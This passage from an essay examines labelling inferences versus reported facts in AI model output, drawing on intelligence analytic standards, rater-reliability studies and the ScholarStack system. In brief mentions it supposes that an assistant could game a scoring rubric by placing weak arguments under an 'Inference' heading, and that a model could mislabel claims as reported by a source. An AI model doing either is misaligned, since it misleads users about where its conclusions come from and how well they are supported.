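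Agencies have found confidence levels harder to use. Analysts may use these labels, usually high, moderate or low, to state how much confidence they have in the basis for a judgment. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reviewed this practice using information up to April 2019. The 2007 directive required confidence levels but did not define them, and agencies disagreed about the criteria. Some considered only the quality of the sources, while others also weighed the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Senior readers became confused when a sentence gave both a likelihood and a confidence level.

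The 2015 directive told analysts not to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, but according to NIU this did not end the confusion. According to the paper, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. Labels for facts and judgments are simpler than confidence levels, but they could fail in the same way if each developer defines them differently or a model attaches the same label to almost everything.

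### Whether the standards work

Most finished intelligence reports are secret, so outsiders can't easily measure how well analysts follow the directive. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) studied the more basic question of whether different people would give the same report similar marks. They recruited 15 raters who had experience marking essays and either had research degrees or were studying for them. After two hours of training, the raters spent four working days scoring 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine standards, including the one on separating information from judgments.

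Marcoci and colleagues class the reliability of a single rater's total score as poor, at 0.366 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.608, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897. Much of the disagreement came from a standard on the use of pictures and charts, and without that standard the reliability of the three-rater average was 0.759. Agreement between single raters on each standard was also only poor or fair. A developer who has one person check whether an assistant marks its inferences properly can therefore expect a second person to disagree fairly often.

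The raters' comments show two ways such a rule can go wrong. One rater thought the scoring guide rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", even when done badly. An assistant could likewise score well by putting a bad argument under the heading "Inference". Another rater complained that a report got a fair score for stating a probability without explanation but lost points if it explained the probability wrongly. Under such a scheme, writers learn to hide their reasoning, when the purpose of marking inferences is to show it.

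The study did not test whether better-marked reports reached more accurate conclusions. The raters were not intelligence professionals, and the problems came with all the information needed to solve them. Marcoci and colleagues expect real reports to be harder to assess.

Agencies also have to keep training analysts and reviewing their work. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) found that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and US Cyber Command all had programmes for applying the directive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, newly hired analysts at the three centres and military analysts at Cyber Command went without training in the standards. Cyber Command, which had reviewed its reports voluntarily, held no review boards between March 2020 and March 2023. The inspector general warned that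 analysts might apply the standards inconsistently as a result, but did not examine the analysts' reports to see whether they did.

### Designs for research assistants

Scientific papers contain several kinds of inference, and an assistant summarizing a paper can easily blend these with its own. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that a trustworthy synthesis should distinguish, among other things, directly reported observations, interpretations of causes or mechanisms, the authors' hypotheses, and the reviewing system's own conclusions.

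In the CAST case, the link between extra heartbeats and sudden death was an observation, and the idea that the extra heartbeats caused the deaths was an interpretation. The claim that encainide would save lives would have been the assistant's own conclusion. If the assistant had labeled each of these, a doctor could have seen that the conclusion rested on an untested interpretation, but could not have learned from the labels that the drugs were deadly.

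King adds that a sentence's status can depend on where it appears in a paper. A claim in the introduction may only summarize someone else's work, while one in the discussion may be an interpretation of the paper's own results. A system that stores both as facts loses this difference before it writes anything. He also wants the synthesis to show whether findings are independent, since several papers may analyse the same data. King makes these recommendations in a survey of the field and does not report a test of them.

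*ScholarStack* (Yin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from the Chinese company Alibaba that records similar distinctions. The system turns a collection of papers into three linked layers. The first contains facts, each with its study conditions and the location of the sentences it came from. The second organizes these facts by method, dataset and topic, and records whether a paper's authors chose a category or the system inferred it. The third contains interpretations that synthesize multiple papers.

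Each synthesis has three parts: an account, which states the interpretation; a scope, which lists the studies and conditions it covers; and a basis, which cites the facts behind it. The system marks every cited fact as supporting, opposing or limiting. A limiting fact restricts where the account applies without contradicting it. The table shows an example from the paper, about algorithms that fit mathematical models to data, and the same format applied to the pools.

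| Part | Example from *ScholarStack* | The pools |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Two algorithms, SAGA and Prox-SVRG, reuse earlier calculations in different ways, and related work extends the approach to another class of problem | The closures probably led people to join Seaview |
| Scope | Three named papers | The two documents, for April |
| Supporting | A description of the method in each paper | Both pools were shut; membership doubled |
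| Opposing | None listed | None found |
| Limiting | SAGA's guarantee holds under stated conditions; a rival may do better in some experiments | Neither document gives the new members' reasons |
| Review status | The stored original is unreviewed | Unreviewed |

The system rejects a synthesis if it cites a fact that isn't in the records. A separate check covers whether the cited facts support the synthesis, and even a synthesis made entirely from verified facts starts out unverified. This is the right default, because the CAST inference also combined two well-supported facts. If a paper or a fact changes, the system can identify which syntheses depend on it and need rechecking. In one series of research tasks, the system narrowed one of its earlier syntheses because of evidence found while assessing a new idea.

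Yin and colleagues tested the system on 797 questions, each about at least two papers. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, scored the answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether the strength of each assertion matched the evidence. With all three layers, the answers averaged 18.41 out of 20, compared with 8.46 when the same model received the full papers. That baseline may have been unusually weak, since it scored only 1.11 out of 4 for correctness despite having the full papers. The first two layers alone averaged 17.01, which is a better baseline for judging what the syntheses add. Adding the third layer raised the score for combining papers from 2.80 to 3.48.

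The results were less clear when the system wrote the related-work sections of research papers. The share of false claims fell from 1.81 to 1.15 per cent and the share with the wrong citation fell from 2.14 to 1.10 per cent, but the share that could not be verified rose from 4.23 to 5.31 per cent. These tests compare whole systems, so they can't separate the effect of labelling a synthesis from the effect of better-organized notes.

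### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including on honesty and uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking favours marking an inference as uncertain when the model is probably right and withholding it when the model is probably wrong, so the model has to estimate which is more likely.

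Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also tells them to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. Under these principles, Claude shouldn't write either version of Wikipedia's sentence about the United Nations and the 160 wars since its creation, even though the facts in both are correct.

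However, principles about confidence don't settle how an assistant should treat its sources. An assistant could be rightly confident that the town had no public pool open in April and say so without a hedge. The answer would be true and well calibrated, but the user might still believe that the newspaper had reported it. To prevent that, a developer also needs to instruct the assistant to show where each conclusion came from.

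### Objections to marking

Readers may ignore the labels. Someone in a hurry might remember that the closures made people join Seaview and forget the word "probably". Even senior officials, whose work depends on confidence levels, can misunderstand them. Plain wording should help, because readers can understand "neither document gives a reason" without the explanation they would need for a coloured tag or the phrase "cross-article synthesis inference". But this is only a reasonable guess, because neither Marcoci's study nor the tests of ScholarStack measured whether labels make readers rely less on a conclusion.

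An experiment on whether marking inferences helps people judge them would need both sound and unsound conclusions, with each one shown to some people marked as an inference and to others as a plain assertion. If marking reduced trust only in the unsound conclusions, it would be helping people judge. If it reduced trust in both equally, it would only be making people warier, and they would reject good answers along with bad ones.

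Labels can also disappear when someone passes the answer on. The tools that summarized documents about TikTok presented a senator's opinion as fact by leaving out the attribution, and "the assistant infers" is just as easy to leave out. In a deep research system, one model may mark an inference in its notes and another may copy it into the final report as a finding. Storing the label with the claim, as *ScholarStack* does, preserves it inside the system, but once a user pastes the conclusion into an email, readers can recognize it as an inference only from the wording of the sentence.

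Models may apply the wrong label, and a mistaken "reported by the source" is worse than no label because it discourages checking. Yin and colleagues had a model sort 80 claims by their relation to a cited paper: supported by it, overstating it, merely on the same topic, or irrelevant. The model sorted 37 correctly when given the article's text and 41 when given the system's records of the paper. These results are discouraging because much of a labelling assistant's job is telling support from overstatement, although the test was small and used one model.

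Labeling a sentence as reported or inferred makes its claim easier to test. If the assistant marks a sentence as reported, a second model can look for the claim in the cited passage and flag it if it isn't there. If the assistant marks it as inferred, the second model can check each premise and whether the conclusion follows. An unmarked sentence needs both tests, and a failure doesn't show whether the assistant misread a source or reasoned badly.

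A more serious worry is that an assistant allowed to say anything it labels "this is my inference" could offer a guess about every question, and a user may prefer a bad guess to an honest admission that the answer isn't in the documents. The intelligence directive limits this by requiring relevant information and coherent reasoning behind every judgment, and by asking analysts to assess plausible alternatives. A similar rule would let an assistant offer the closures as a likely reason for Seaview's growth, since the timing fits and the obvious alternative explanation is easy to name. It would not let the assistant guess that Mill Lane's boiler failed because the council had neglected it, because neither document contains anything about the council's maintenance.

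Even a well-supported inference can be too dangerous to present in a way that encourages someone to act on it. In 1988, an assistant could have met all of these requirements and told a patient with an irregular heartbeat after a heart attack that encainide would probably help. A trial reported the next year found that the drug increased deaths among such patients.

Finally, marking every inference would make answers hard to read. Even "Harbour Street stayed closed for more than two months" takes a small calculation, and readers who saw warnings on sentences like that would soon stop noticing them. ODNI asks for explicit assumptions only where an argument depends on them or where they fill an important gap. An assistant following the same principle could give the two months without comment. For the April closure, it could state each pool's dates with a citation and begin the next sentence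 with "so" to show that the conclusion follows from those dates. CiteEval already treats sentences of that kind as a separate category. The explanation for Seaview's growth needs an explicit label, because readers can't supply the missing link from the documents.
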